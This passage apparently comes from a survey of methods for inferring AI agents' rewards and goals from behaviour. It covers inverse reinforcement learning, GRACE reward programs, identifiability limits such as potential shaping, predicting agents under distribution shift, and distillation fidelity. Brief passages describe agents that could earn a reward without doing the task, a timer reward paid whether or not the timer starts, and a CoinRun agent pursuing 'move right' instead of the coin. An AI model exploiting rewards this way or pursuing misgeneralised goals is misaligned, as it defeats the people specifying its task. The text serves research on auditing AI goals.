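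Margin methods also have trouble with inconsistent behaviour. If an agent usually picks A but sometimes picks B, no single policy beats every alternative unless A and B are exactly tied. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a modern version with a *slack variable* for each state and action, which lets the observed policy lose some comparisons in exchange for a penalty. This allows for a few odd choices, but it doesn't explain why an agent would pick A in 73% of cases and not 95%.

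### Maximum entropy

In 2008, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a behavioural model in which better behaviour is exponentially more likely. A *trajectory* ξ is a whole sequence of states and actions, and R(ξ) is its total reward. The model gives it the probability

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.

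Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between A and B, and nothing else follows from the choice. It picks A 73% of the time. Dividing P(A) by P(B) cancels Z, so

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1.

Rewards of 1 and 0 fit this behaviour, and so do 101 and 100, because the choice probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards. The inferred difference also depends on the *temperature*, a number that divides the rewards before the exponential is taken and sets how random the agent is. The calculation above uses a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, the same 73% would imply a difference of about 2.

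Rawat and Rust show that when a choice affects later states, the same calculation gives a difference in Q-values instead of rewards. The agent may pick A because A itself has a higher reward or because A leads to a better state. To separate the two, the analyst has to work out how much of the difference comes from future rewards, which depends on the transition probabilities and the discount factor.

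*Entropy* measures how random a choice is, and for a set of probabilities p it equals −Σ p ln p. The method gets its name from another way of deriving the formula. Many policies may match the demonstrator's average feature totals, and the exponential formula describes the one with the highest entropy, so it adds no pattern to the behaviour beyond what those totals require. When transitions are random, the formula is biased towards risky behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices.

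Fitting the weights is fairly simple to describe. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, give the slope of the log-likelihood, which is the direction in which to move the weights:

slope = observed feature totals − expected feature totals.

The analyst starts with a guess at the weights, computes the policy they imply, and works out the total of each feature under that policy. If the demonstrator spent more time on motorways than the policy would, the analyst raises the weight on motorways. The analyst repeats these steps until the totals match. Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, and according to Rawat and Rust it was nearly 80% accurate on routes not used in the fitting.

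The formula doesn't specify why the agent's choices vary. Machine-learning researchers usually suppose that the agent gets a bonus for randomness, equal to the entropy of its choices. If A has a reward of 1 and B has a reward of 0, always picking A earns 1, tossing a fair coin earns 0.5 + 0.69 = 1.19, and picking A 73% of the time earns 0.73 + 0.58 = 1.31, the highest possible total. Economists usually suppose that the agent always picks the better option, but that each option's reward includes a shock that changes every time and that only the agent sees. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that for a standard distribution of shocks the two accounts imply exactly the same behaviour, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them. They still explain an AI system differently, because in the first the system chooses at random and in the second it responds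 to an input that the analyst left out.

### A distribution over rewards

Maximum margin and maximum entropy each return a single reward function, with no indication of how many others would have done nearly as well. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), compute a probability for every candidate reward function R, given the recorded behaviour D:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R).

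P(R) is the *prior*, or how plausible the analyst found R before seeing any behaviour. P(D | R) is the probability of the behaviour if R were the reward. ∝ means "proportional to".

Suppose an analyst thinks that the agent's rewards for A and B differ by 0, 1 or 2, with equal probability. If the agent picks A in 7 choices out of 10, the probabilities become about 25%, 56% and 18%. A difference of 1 is the best guess, but there is a fair chance that the agent has no preference. If it picks A in 73 choices out of 100, the probability of a difference of 1 rises above 99.9%. But no number of choices can show whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 101 and 100, so only the prior can favour one pair over the other.

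There are far too many reward functions to list when the number of states is realistic, so Ramachandran and Amir sample them using a random walk that visits each one roughly in proportion to its probability. The analyst can then check whether several samples agree on the point of interest, which helps guard against reading too much into one of them.

Their behavioural model also uses the exponential formula and treats a poor choice as a mistake. It computes the value of each action as if the agent would make no mistakes afterwards, whereas maximum entropy takes into account the randomness in the agent's later choices.

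Ramachandran and Amir also showed that the maximum-margin solution is the most probable reward function under one prior, which favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere. Rawat and Rust conclude that margin methods implicitly assume sparse rewards. In the corridor, the penalty λ plays the same role as that prior. I expect most analysts would find it easier to argue about a stated prior than about a penalty setting, although a prior over reward functions is hard to choose well.

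### Rewards a person can read

An inferred reward explains something only if a person can understand it, and the simplest readable form is a list of weights on named features. Shah and colleagues built a grid of 36 tiles, each with one type of terrain, and simulated two kinds of traveller heading to the same corner. One kind prefers grass and the other prefers rocks, and neither can enter water. The algorithm received ten routes from each kind, shuffled and unlabelled. It sorted the routes into groups while fitting a set of weights to each group, which gives each group a short profile such as "likes grass".

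The algorithm also looked for tiles that were off limits to everyone. It correctly marked the water, but it marked several ordinary tiles too, because a record of routes does not show whether travellers avoided a tile or just had no reason to go there.

Weights are readable only if the features are, and they can describe only what the features cover. If the analyst of a CoinRun agent supplies "distance to the coin" but not "distance to the right-hand wall", the inferred reward function will put the weight on distance to the coin. The logical rules that Veronese and colleagues extracted from a driving agent have the same limitation. A reward function can also be a decision tree with a number at each leaf, which can express conditions such as "grass is good only when the goal is near".

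Many recent methods use a neural network for the reward instead, because it can learn its own features. Rawat and Rust describe a system fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips that improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Its reward function has 360 million parameters. A neural reward can also carry over to new conditions. In one experiment they describe, researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot, and an inferred neural reward was still good enough to train it to crawl. But a neural reward is itself a black box, so an analyst using one to explain another network would need to fit a readable student model to the reward as well.

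### GRACE: rewards written as programs

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, use a language model to write the reward function as a short Python program. The language model first sees some expert demonstrations and writes a set of candidate programs. The system then scores each program r by its *fitness*,

f(r) = E[log D(s)] over expert states + E[log(1 − D(s))] over other states,

where D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a | s)) and π(a | s) is the probability that a policy takes action a. D is close to 1 where the reward is high and close to 0 where it is low, so a program scores well if it gives high rewards to the expert's states and low rewards to the rest.

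A program's code can't be adjusted in small, continuous steps, so the system improves the candidates by *evolutionary search*. It selects a program, favouring fitter ones, and shows the language model its code and some states it scored wrongly. The language model writes a corrected version, and the system keeps only the fittest programs for the next round. In some experiments, the system also trains an agent on the best program and adds that agent's behaviour to the non-expert examples, which can reveal ways to earn the reward without doing the task.

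BabyAI, one of the three test beds, is a set of grid worlds with instructions such as "go to the red ball". On all 20 levels that Sapora and colleagues used, eight demonstrations were enough to produce a program that ranked every expert state in the test data above the others. The task was easier than inferring a goal from the route, because levels end on success and they counted only the last state of each demonstration as an expert state, so the program only had to recognise a finished level.

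They then trained new agents on the inferred rewards and measured how often the agents succeeded. For comparison, they trained agents on the true reward and on the output of GAIL, an older method that trains a neural network to tell expert behaviour from other behaviour. GAIL had 2,000 demonstrations per level.

| BabyAI level | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
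| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Open the door in a given location | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Sort two balls by colour (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GRACE matched or beat GAIL on every level. Sapora and colleagues designed the three levels marked "new" because the language model might have seen the public ones in its training data. Agents trained on the true reward almost always failed two of the new levels, so those two are a poor test of the inferred rewards. On the third, GRACE's agents succeeded less than half as often as agents trained on the true reward. GRACE's strong results on the public levels may therefore be partly due to the language model having seen those levels before, though a single level is weak evidence.

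Agents trained with GRACE's reward programs did much better on one of the door levels than agents trained with the true reward. The true reward on that level comes only with success, whereas GRACE's programs can include *shaping*, which is extra reward for progress, such as getting closer to the target. Shaping helps a new agent learn, but it need not correspond to anything in the demonstrator. A program's success at training new agents is therefore an imperfect measure of whether it explains the demonstrator.

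On MuJoCo, a simulator of walking robots, the programs worked fairly well on three of the four tasks. On Humanoid, the most complex robot, they scored about 5,800 to 5,900, compared with about 6,500 for two neural methods. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model handles long lists of numbers poorly. They also tested GRACE on three tasks in an Android phone's clock app, using 8 to 12 human demonstrations of each.

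The printed programs vary in readability. The one for setting a timer gives 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 for typing the correct digits in order, and 100 for an exact match. Anyone who can read Python can see that the agent gets the full 100 whether or not it starts the timer, and that the program treats an instruction with no recognisable time as a request for 60 seconds.

The program for Hopper, a one-legged robot, is much harder to interpret. It adds and subtracts multiples of numbered measurements, such as "feature 5", according to whether the expert's values tended to be positive or negative. This describes how the expert's states differ from other states, but it is hard to see a goal in it. The comments are also wrong in places, so a reader who trusted them would misunderstand the reward. According to one comment, negative values of feature 0 earn a bonus, but the code subtracts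 2.5 when the feature is −1 and 2 when it is +1.

Some programs also captured only part of the task. For the level with two doors, GRACE often produced a reward that did not depend on the order in which the agent had to open them. For the level with two coloured balls, it sometimes produced one that rewarded picking up both balls and dropping them anywhere. Sapora and colleagues could fix such errors by adding an example of the wrong behaviour, once they had thought of one or a trained agent had produced one.

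### Three meanings of "the model's reward"

People use "the model's reward" to mean three different things. The *training reward* is the signal developers used to train the system. A *represented goal* is something inside the system that stands for an outcome and which the system uses to choose its actions. A *fitted reward* is any function that would produce the system's behaviour under some behavioural model.

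Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that fits an agent's behaviour, and this may differ from the reward used in training. In CoinRun, the training reward came from the coin, but "move right" fitted the agent's behaviour better once the coin had moved. GRACE inferred reward functions from BabyAI demonstrations even though they came from a hand-written program that never had a training reward.

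In fact, a fitted reward always exists under the exponential model, provided every action has some chance of being taken. Rawat and Rust point out that an analyst can simply set

r(s, a) = ln π(a | s),

the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. For the agent that picks A 73% of the time, this gives rewards of −0.31 and −1.31, which differ by 1 as they should. It also works over many steps. At temperature 1, the value of a state is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over the actions. With this reward the sum is just the sum of the agent's action probabilities, which is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. No state is then worth more than any other, so the agent has no reason to plan, and it reproduces its old behaviour exactly.

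A reward of this kind would fit a thermostat with a random fault as well as it fits a chess program, so a perfect fit is no evidence that a system has goals. It also doesn't explain the behaviour, because it only restates the policy in different units.

A fitted reward may match the training reward if training made the system nearly optimal and the behavioural model is about right. Behaviour alone cannot show whether the system represents a goal, so an analyst would have to examine or alter its internals to find out.

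## Mathematical limits on what behaviour can reveal

Even an analyst who could watch a system for as long as she liked and record everything it did without error could not learn some things about it. Researchers have worked out fairly exactly what some of those things are.

### Students that match their teachers

Say a teacher computes T(x) = x, and the analyst samples it at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The student

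S(x) = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

matches every sample, because the product is zero at all four points. At x = 4, however, the teacher outputs 4 and the student outputs 28. Multiplying the product by another constant would give any other output there, so the samples alone place no limit on how wrong the student can be.

The same is true of yes-or-no facts. A loan application with 20 of them can be filled in about a million ways. If the analyst tests 10,000 of these, a student can match the teacher on all of them and still give any combination of answers on the rest.

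Random sampling can test how often a student agrees with its teacher on familiar inputs. If the two disagreed on more than 0.1% of applications, a random sample of 3,000 would contain at least one mismatch about 95% of the time. Finding no mismatches is good evidence that the models rarely disagree on applications drawn in the same way. It doesn't guarantee that they agree on unfamiliar inputs, such as applications from another region, or that they work in the same way.

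Two programs can agree on every input and still compute their outputs differently. To add up the whole numbers from 1 to n, one program might keep a running total, while another computes n(n + 1)/2. Both return 5,050 for n = 100, and they match for every other n, so even testing every input would not show whether they work in the same way. To find out, an observer would have to look inside the programs or measure something other than their outputs, such as running time, which grows much faster with n for the program that keeps a running total.

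### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

An analyst can compare a student model's output with its teacher's, but she never observes the reward function she is trying to infer, only the actions it is supposed to explain.

An example environment has three states, A, B and C. In A and B the agent can "go" to the next state or "stay" where it is, and the episode ends at C. The agent earns 1 for reaching C and nothing otherwise, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent's best policy is to go at every step.

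*Potential shaping* turns a reward function R₁ into

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state and Φ, the *potential*, assigns a number to each state. Let Φ be 2 at B and 0 elsewhere. Every step that ends at B then gains 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and every step that starts at B loses 2.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay at A | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | 1.8 |
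| Stay at B | 0 | −0.2 |
| B to C | 1 | −1 |

The best policy under the shaped rewards is still to go at every step, although anyone reading them would think that the agent likes arriving at B and dislikes C. From B, going straight to C gives a total discounted reward of −1, waiting one step first gives −0.2 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.1, and staying for ever gives −2. Waiting one step is also worse by 0.1 under the original reward, since it delays a reward of 1.

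This works because the added terms cancel. The potential added when the agent enters a state is subtracted on the next step, so over a whole trajectory only −Φ of the starting state is left, which is the same whatever the agent does. The shaped reward for reaching C is 1 − Φ(B), so the analyst can make it any number by choosing Φ(B).

The potential must be zero at a terminal state because no later step can cancel it out. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) specify this condition in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If the potential were −2 at C and 0 elsewhere, reaching C would give a reward of −0.8, and the agent would do better to stay at B forever.

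Ng and colleagues introduced potential shaping, a way of changing a reward function, in 1999 and proved that it preserves the optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) combines it with *redistribution over next states*, which changes the rewards for an action's possible next states but keeps their average the same. This leaves the action's expected return unchanged. For example, if an action leads to a red room or a blue room with equal chance, rewards of 2 for red and 0 for blue have the same average as rewards of 0 for red and 2 for blue. Behaviour can't show which of these reward functions the agent has. The reward for a step that never happens, such as a jump from state A straight to state C, can be anything.

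Skalse and Abate prove that if an agent is noisily rational, its behaviour fixes the reward function up to these two changes and no others. The result covers both of the noisy models in common use, Ramachandran and Amir's and maximum entropy. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ produce the same policy if and only if some potential Φ satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, s′)] = E[R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′)] − Φ(s)

for every state s and action a, where E is an average over next states. The theorem assumes that the analyst knows the temperature, the discount factor and the transition probabilities.

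Some familiar ambiguities are cases of shaping. In a single choice between A and B, rewards of 101 and 100 fit as well as 1 and 0, because a potential of −100 at the start adds 100 to both options. The reward ln π(a | s), which fits any behaviour by restating it, is also a shaped version of the true reward. Under maximum entropy at temperature 1,

ln π(a | s) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s),

so the potential is V, the value of each state.

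Optimal behaviour fixes the reward less. Skalse and Abate show that R₂ has the same optimal actions as R₁ if and only if there is a number ψ(s) for each state such that

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. The analyst can therefore choose any value for each state and penalise each wrong action by any amount. If the agent at B always goes, staying there might cost it a thousandth or a million.

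An agent that sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about its reward function than an optimal agent does, because the frequency of a mistake depends on how much worse it is than the best action. Under Ramachandran and Amir's model with a temperature of 1, the agent at B goes 52.5% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 0.1 in value between going and waiting. A larger penalty for waiting would raise the percentage. Noisy behaviour therefore determines how the reward function ranks every policy in that environment, while optimal behaviour generally determines only which policies are best.

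### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues point out that this ambiguity is harmless for a given use of the reward function if every reward that fits the data gives the same answer. Someone training a new agent in the same environment, for example, can use either column of the table, since both lead to the same policy.

The difference between the columns matters more when the reward is used as an explanation. A reader who goes by the sign of the reward will answer "Does the agent want to reach C?" differently for each column. But some statements hold in both, such as that going from B is worth 0.1 more than waiting one step. Shaping never changes such differences between actions, so they are safer to report than the rewards themselves. However, they describe the agent's choices and not what it is trying to achieve.

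The ambiguity also matters when the environment changes. Suppose the discount factor drops from 0.9 to 0.7. Under the original reward, the agent should still go to C. Under the shaped reward, the total penalty for staying at B forever is now 0.2/0.3 = 0.67, which is less than the penalty for going to C, so we would predict that the agent stays at B. If the potential at B were 1,000 instead of 2, a drop from 0.9 to 0.899 would be enough to change the prediction.

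A small change in the transition probabilities can do the same. Suppose "go" from A now jumps directly to C one time in a hundred. That jump never happened before, so a reward function that assigned it −1,000 would have fitted the old behaviour perfectly. The same reward function would now predict that the agent never leaves A.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. If the transition probabilities change at all, some reward functions that fitted the old behaviour equally well will differ in the new environment by the largest amount possible on their scale. A change in the discount factor has the same effect wherever actions affect what happens next. This is a problem for the economists Rawat and Rust describe, who infer preferences mainly to predict what people would do under new policies.

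These are worst cases, and few analysts would propose a reward of −1,000 for an impossible jump. Considering only simple reward functions excludes most of the strange ones, but it relies on an assumption about the agent that the recorded behaviour cannot confirm.

Watching the agent in several environments is a better remedy. Skalse and Abate credit Cao and colleagues with showing, in 2021, that this reduces the ambiguity when the reward depends only on the state and the action. In the three-state example, suppose the agent earns the rewards in the table for choosing an action, whether or not the action works, and that a gate is added at B that opens on one try in ten. The agent should keep trying under the original reward but give up under the shaped reward, where each failed try earns −1 and staying earns −0.2. Watching the agent at the gate therefore rules out one of the two rewards.

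The gate would not help if the reward could depend on where each step takes the agent. Each failed try would then count as a step from B to B and carry a penalty of only 0.2, so the shaped reward would again predict that the agent keeps trying. Ng's theorem implies that changing the transition probabilities cannot reveal potential shaping of this kind, though changing the discount factor can, as the example with 0.7 shows.

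People who study AI systems have an advantage over economists here because they can often build the new environment they need, as Langosco and colleagues did with CoinRun.

### A wrong model of the agent

All these results assume that the analyst has the right behavioural model. Under *misspecification*, the agent's behaviour follows from its reward by one rule, g, but the analyst assumes a different rule, f. If the true reward is R, the analyst observes the policy g(R) and looks for a reward R′ with f(R′) = g(R). This R′ can fit the observed policy perfectly and still be far from R.

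Skalse and Abate worked out which errors each standard model tolerates. The assumption that the agent is optimal tolerates none. An analyst who uses Ramachandran and Amir's model will still find the right optimal policies as long as the agent takes every action at least some of the time and takes the best ones most often. But she will recover the full ranking of policies only if she is wrong about nothing except the temperature, which sets how random the agent is. The same limit applies to recovering the ranking with the maximum entropy model. An earlier summary, Skalse and Abate's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), places maximum entropy between the other two models in robustness.

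None of the three models is robust to an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small. Suppose the shaped column in the table is the agent's true reward and the agent uses a discount factor of 0.9, so it goes to C. An analyst who assumes 0.7 would expect an agent with that reward to settle at B. When she sees it go to C, she rejects the true reward.

Skalse and Abate find the result for discount factors surprising, because people often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and it can be hard to work out afterwards. Developers of an AI agent will usually have a record of the discount factor they used in training, and may also have the simulator. That removes some of the difficulty, though a trained agent need not behave as if it were maximising return at that discount factor.

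Small errors in the recorded policy can also lead to large errors in the inferred reward. If an agent picks one option 50.1% of the time and the analyst records 49.9%, the analyst will get its preference backwards. Skalse and Abate note that their proof relies on agents that are nearly indifferent between everything, which they consider unlikely, so this result is less worrying than the one about discount factors.

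Some agents do not fit any single discount factor. People seem to discount *hyperbolically*, so that a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its value, where k is a constant. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit afterwards has a reward of 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at first, so the agent should buy the membership. After that, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and the agent would rather go home.

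An agent that doesn't foresee its change of mind will buy a gym membership and never use it. An analyst who assumes ordinary discounting cannot explain this as a plan to get fit, and will probably conclude that the agent enjoys buying memberships. Skalse and Abate prove that even an analyst who knows the correct form of discounting cannot, in general, identify the policy that is best for such an agent from its behaviour alone.

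### Separating reward from rationality

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that an analyst cannot avoid choosing a behavioural model by inferring it from the same data as the reward. In the paper, a *planner*, p, is the rule that turns a reward function R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes all of an agent's skill, bias and error, and the analyst has to infer both p and R from π.

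Any reward function fits any policy if the planner is free to vary, because the analyst can suppose that the agent ignores its reward and just follows the policy. This is easy to prove. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show why the natural response, preferring simple explanations, does not help.

They measure the complexity K of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Suppose (p, R) is the true explanation. A program that writes out p and R needs only a few more lines to run p on R and obtain π. From π, a few more lines produce any of these:

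- a planner that always follows π, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that takes whatever action earns the most right now, with a reward of 1 for each action that π takes and 0 for every other
- a planner that takes whatever action earns the least right now, with the same rewards made negative

Each of these fits the behaviour perfectly, and its complexity is at most K(p, R) + c, where c is the length of the extra lines. This holds for every pair (p, R) that fits, including the shortest, so the three are always among the simplest explanations.

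Reversing the signs causes more trouble. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. Then (−p, −R) also fits the behaviour and is about as simple as (p, R). An agent that wants to win at chess and plays brilliantly behaves exactly like one that wants to lose and always picks the worst move for that goal. Neither the games nor a preference for short programs can rule out the second description, though hardly anyone would take it seriously.

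Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the analyst knows everything the agent would do, and the reversed explanation makes the same predictions in every environment. In this respect the problem is worse than potential shaping.

The argument depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character and every other explanation is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, because operations such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number should be short in any sensible language. They also conjecture that the true explanation of a person's behaviour is much more complex than the three in the list, since it has to specify every bias and how strong it is. The result about reversed signs does not depend on this conjecture.

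This ambiguity does not matter for prediction, since all of these explanations predict the same actions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, compares them to two theories of physics that agree on every observation. Anyone who only wants predictions can use either theory, regardless of which is more probable. The post contrasts this with preferences, where someone who wants to help the agent has to act on one explanation, and choosing the reversed one would mean working against the agent. Someone who wants to know whether an AI system's goals are dangerous also has to choose between explanations.

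People can judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, which go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. An analyst of an AI system can sometimes support such assumptions with evidence from outside the behaviour she is explaining. If developers trained a chess program by reinforcing wins, that is a good reason to think it is not trying to lose. But such evidence is not conclusive, as the CoinRun agents showed.

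### Predicting an agent in a new environment

An analyst might be able to predict what an agent will do next without knowing its reward function. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study how well this works when the environment changes. Their assumptions favour the observer, who can see how well each outcome serves the agent's goal and knows that the agent picks whichever decision it expects to serve that goal best. The agent also has correct beliefs about the effects of each decision in the environment where she watched it. The only thing she doesn't know is the agent's *world model*, the causes and effects it uses to work out what would happen in other environments.

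In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, here called P and Q. There are five equally common types of patient, which neither the system nor the observer can tell apart directly. Blood pressure has two levels, 0 and 1.

| Patient type | Blood pressure | Recovers with P | Recovers with Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| 2 | 0 | no | yes |
| 3 | 0 | yes | no |
| 4 | 1 | yes | yes |
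| 5 | 0 | no | no |

Q works for 60% of patients and P for 40%, so the system prescribes Q. Now suppose that every patient also takes a second drug, which sets blood pressure to level 1. The records show how patients who were already at level 1 respond, but these are only 40% of the total, and there is no data on how the other 60% would respond at that level. So Q might now work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of patients, and P for anywhere from 20% to 80%.

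Bellot and colleagues describe two world models that both match the records exactly. In one, Q would now work for 80% of patients and P for 20%. In the other, Q would work for 40% and P for 80%. The system could have learned either, so the observer cannot tell which treatment it will prescribe.

She can sometimes rule a decision out. Let z be the new condition, and P(z) the share of cases that already met it. In the simplest case, where the agent has no other information about the patient, she can be sure that it will not choose d* if some other decision d satisfies

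P(z) × (success of d − success of d*) > 1 − P(z),

where both success rates are among the cases that already met the condition. With treatments P and Q, the left side is 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 and the right side is 0.6, so the test fails. If 80% of patients had already been at level 1, with the same success rates, the left side would be 0.4 and the right side 0.2, and she could be certain of Q. This fits the common-sense view that prediction is safer when the new conditions were already common.

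Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. The table gives the range of possible values, in percentage points, for the system's own estimate of Q's advantage over P.

| What the observer knows | Q's advantage over P |
| --- | --- |
| The system's beliefs match the records exactly | −40 to 80 |
| Its beliefs may be off by a total of up to 0.1 | −55 to 88 |
| It pursues a substitute for recovery, which it achieves in at least 90% of recoveries | −64 to 82 |
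| It pursues a substitute with an unknown link to recovery | −100 to 100 |

Modest errors in the assumptions widen the range only modestly. But if the observer knows nothing about how the system's own goal relates to the one she measures, she can learn nothing about the system's choice from the records.

Bellot and colleagues prove that she also can't rule out any decision, whatever she has seen before, if she and the system know that something about blood pressure will change but not what. Data from the new setting can help a little. If she and the system learn that 90% of the new patients are at level 1, Q's advantage among those patients must be at least −55 points. Watching the system in several environments narrows the range further, and so does knowing more about how blood pressure affects recovery.

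Behaviour leaves some questions unanswered even in the original environment. One test of fairness compares a person's expected outcome with what it would have been had they belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues ask what an agent's own world model implies about this difference. If 70% of a group do well under some decision, the model could imply that belonging to the other group would have lowered that figure by as much as 70 points or raised it by as much as 30. The range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero. An auditor who had only a lending agent's decisions and their results could therefore never show that the decisions were unfair in this sense according to the agent's world model, or that they were close to fair.

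## Experiments on how closely students agree with their teachers

In experiments, students often fail to match their teachers even on the inputs they trained on. A student that matches its teacher on every input an analyst tries could still, in theory, disagree with it on all others. Most papers report agreement as a single percentage, from which readers can conclude little unless they know which inputs it covers and what a trivial predictor would have scored.

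### Students that could have matched their teachers

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a student disagrees with its teacher only because the student is simpler. In the test, the student has the same architecture as the teacher, so at least one setting of the student's parameters would reproduce the teacher exactly.

Distillation worked in an easy case, where the teacher was a small network for classifying handwritten digits. The teacher had trained on only 200 images, so it classified only about 85% of test images correctly. A student trained on enough images labelled by this teacher agreed with it on over 99% of the test images. The student must therefore have copied nearly all of the teacher's mistakes, which it has to do to explain the teacher's behavior.

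The harder case was CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, where the teacher and student were both 56-layer networks. They agreed on fewer than 80% of test photographs, even after Stanton and colleagues added 50,000 computer-generated images to the training data. The extra images raised agreement but lowered the student's accuracy. With fewer images, the student had been more accurate than its teacher, which is possible only if the two disagree on some photographs.

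Agreement was somewhat higher when the teacher was an ensemble of five networks, reaching 86% with the best training recipe, which blends pairs of photographs. Stanton and colleagues also trained students on a different teacher, built in the same way, and many of these students agreed with the first teacher nearly as often as its own students did. Much of the 86% therefore comes from good classifiers giving the same answers to the same photographs. Any two models that are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of inputs, even if neither learned anything from the other.

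Stanton and colleagues then looked for the cause of the mismatch. Doubling the student's depth raised agreement by only two or three percentage points. Training the student on photographs that weren't in the teacher's training data helped slightly, but agreement still peaked at around 85%. Adding random noise or unrelated photographs of house numbers lowered agreement.

The main problem was the training process, which did not reach a perfect match from an ordinary starting point even though one existed. A 20-layer student matched a teacher with the same architecture on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83.3% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a mixture of random parameters and the teacher's own. The match was still poor when the teacher's share was a quarter or less, but agreement jumped to nearly 100% when the share was 37.5%.

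This cause matters less for readable students. A computer can directly find the exact best fit for a linear model, and a short tree usually can't represent the teacher at all. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) reports that small networks disagreed most with the largest teachers and attributes this to the students' limited capacity, which is the more likely problem for a tree with eight leaves. The comparison with another teacher's students is still useful for any kind of student, but few papers on explanation include it.

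### Accuracy is a poor substitute for agreement

Distillation often makes a student more accurate, but the improvement doesn't by itself show that the student has learned what the teacher computes. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) examined the connection by varying how much data the student had. On a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training set, a student trained on the true labels reached 35.4% accuracy, and one trained on the teacher's outputs reached 60.8%. On the full set, the figures were 74.4% and 76.5%.

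Across data sets and amounts of data, the students that gained the most accuracy from distillation also tended to gain the most agreement with the teacher. Lanzillotta and colleagues therefore revise the earlier conclusion. They think most of the improvement comes with closer agreement, but that complete agreement, which none of their students reached, is unnecessary.

Language models may behave differently. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds that distillation brought students closer to their teachers than ordinary training did, but that this agreement had only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation with the students' performance. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) includes an example from models that work with computer code. Researchers rewrote programs without changing their behaviour and compared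 the responses of teacher and student. They found discrepancies in up to 62% of cases, which the usual accuracy test had missed.

### Agreement compared with a trivial predictor

Suppose a bank approves 95% of applicants. A "student" that approves everyone has 95% fidelity and explains nothing. Weather forecasters have the same problem in places where it rarely rains, and they deal with it by comparing each forecast with a simple reference forecast. Burger applies this idea to students and calls the result *Target-Model Skill*:

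skill = 1 − D(student, teacher) / D(reference, teacher).

D is the average squared gap between two models' outputs on a stated set of inputs. A skill of 1 means the student matches the teacher exactly, 0 means it does no better than the reference, and a negative value means it does worse.

When the only outputs are "approve" (1) and "decline" (0), D is the share of inputs on which the models differ. The student that explained its teacher's postcode rule in terms of income differed from the teacher on 5% of ordinary applicants. A predictor that approved everyone would have differed on 41%, so the student's skill was 1 − 0.05/0.41 = 0.88. In the region where income and postcode were unrelated, both predictors differed from the teacher on half the applicants, so the student's skill was 0. At the bank that approves 95% of applicants, a student with 95% fidelity would also have a skill of 0.

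Burger also computed the skill of his local students around 50 borderline inputs. The reference predictor always gave the network's average probability in the neighbourhood around each input.

| Distance from the explained input | Share of test inputs | Average squared gap | Skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
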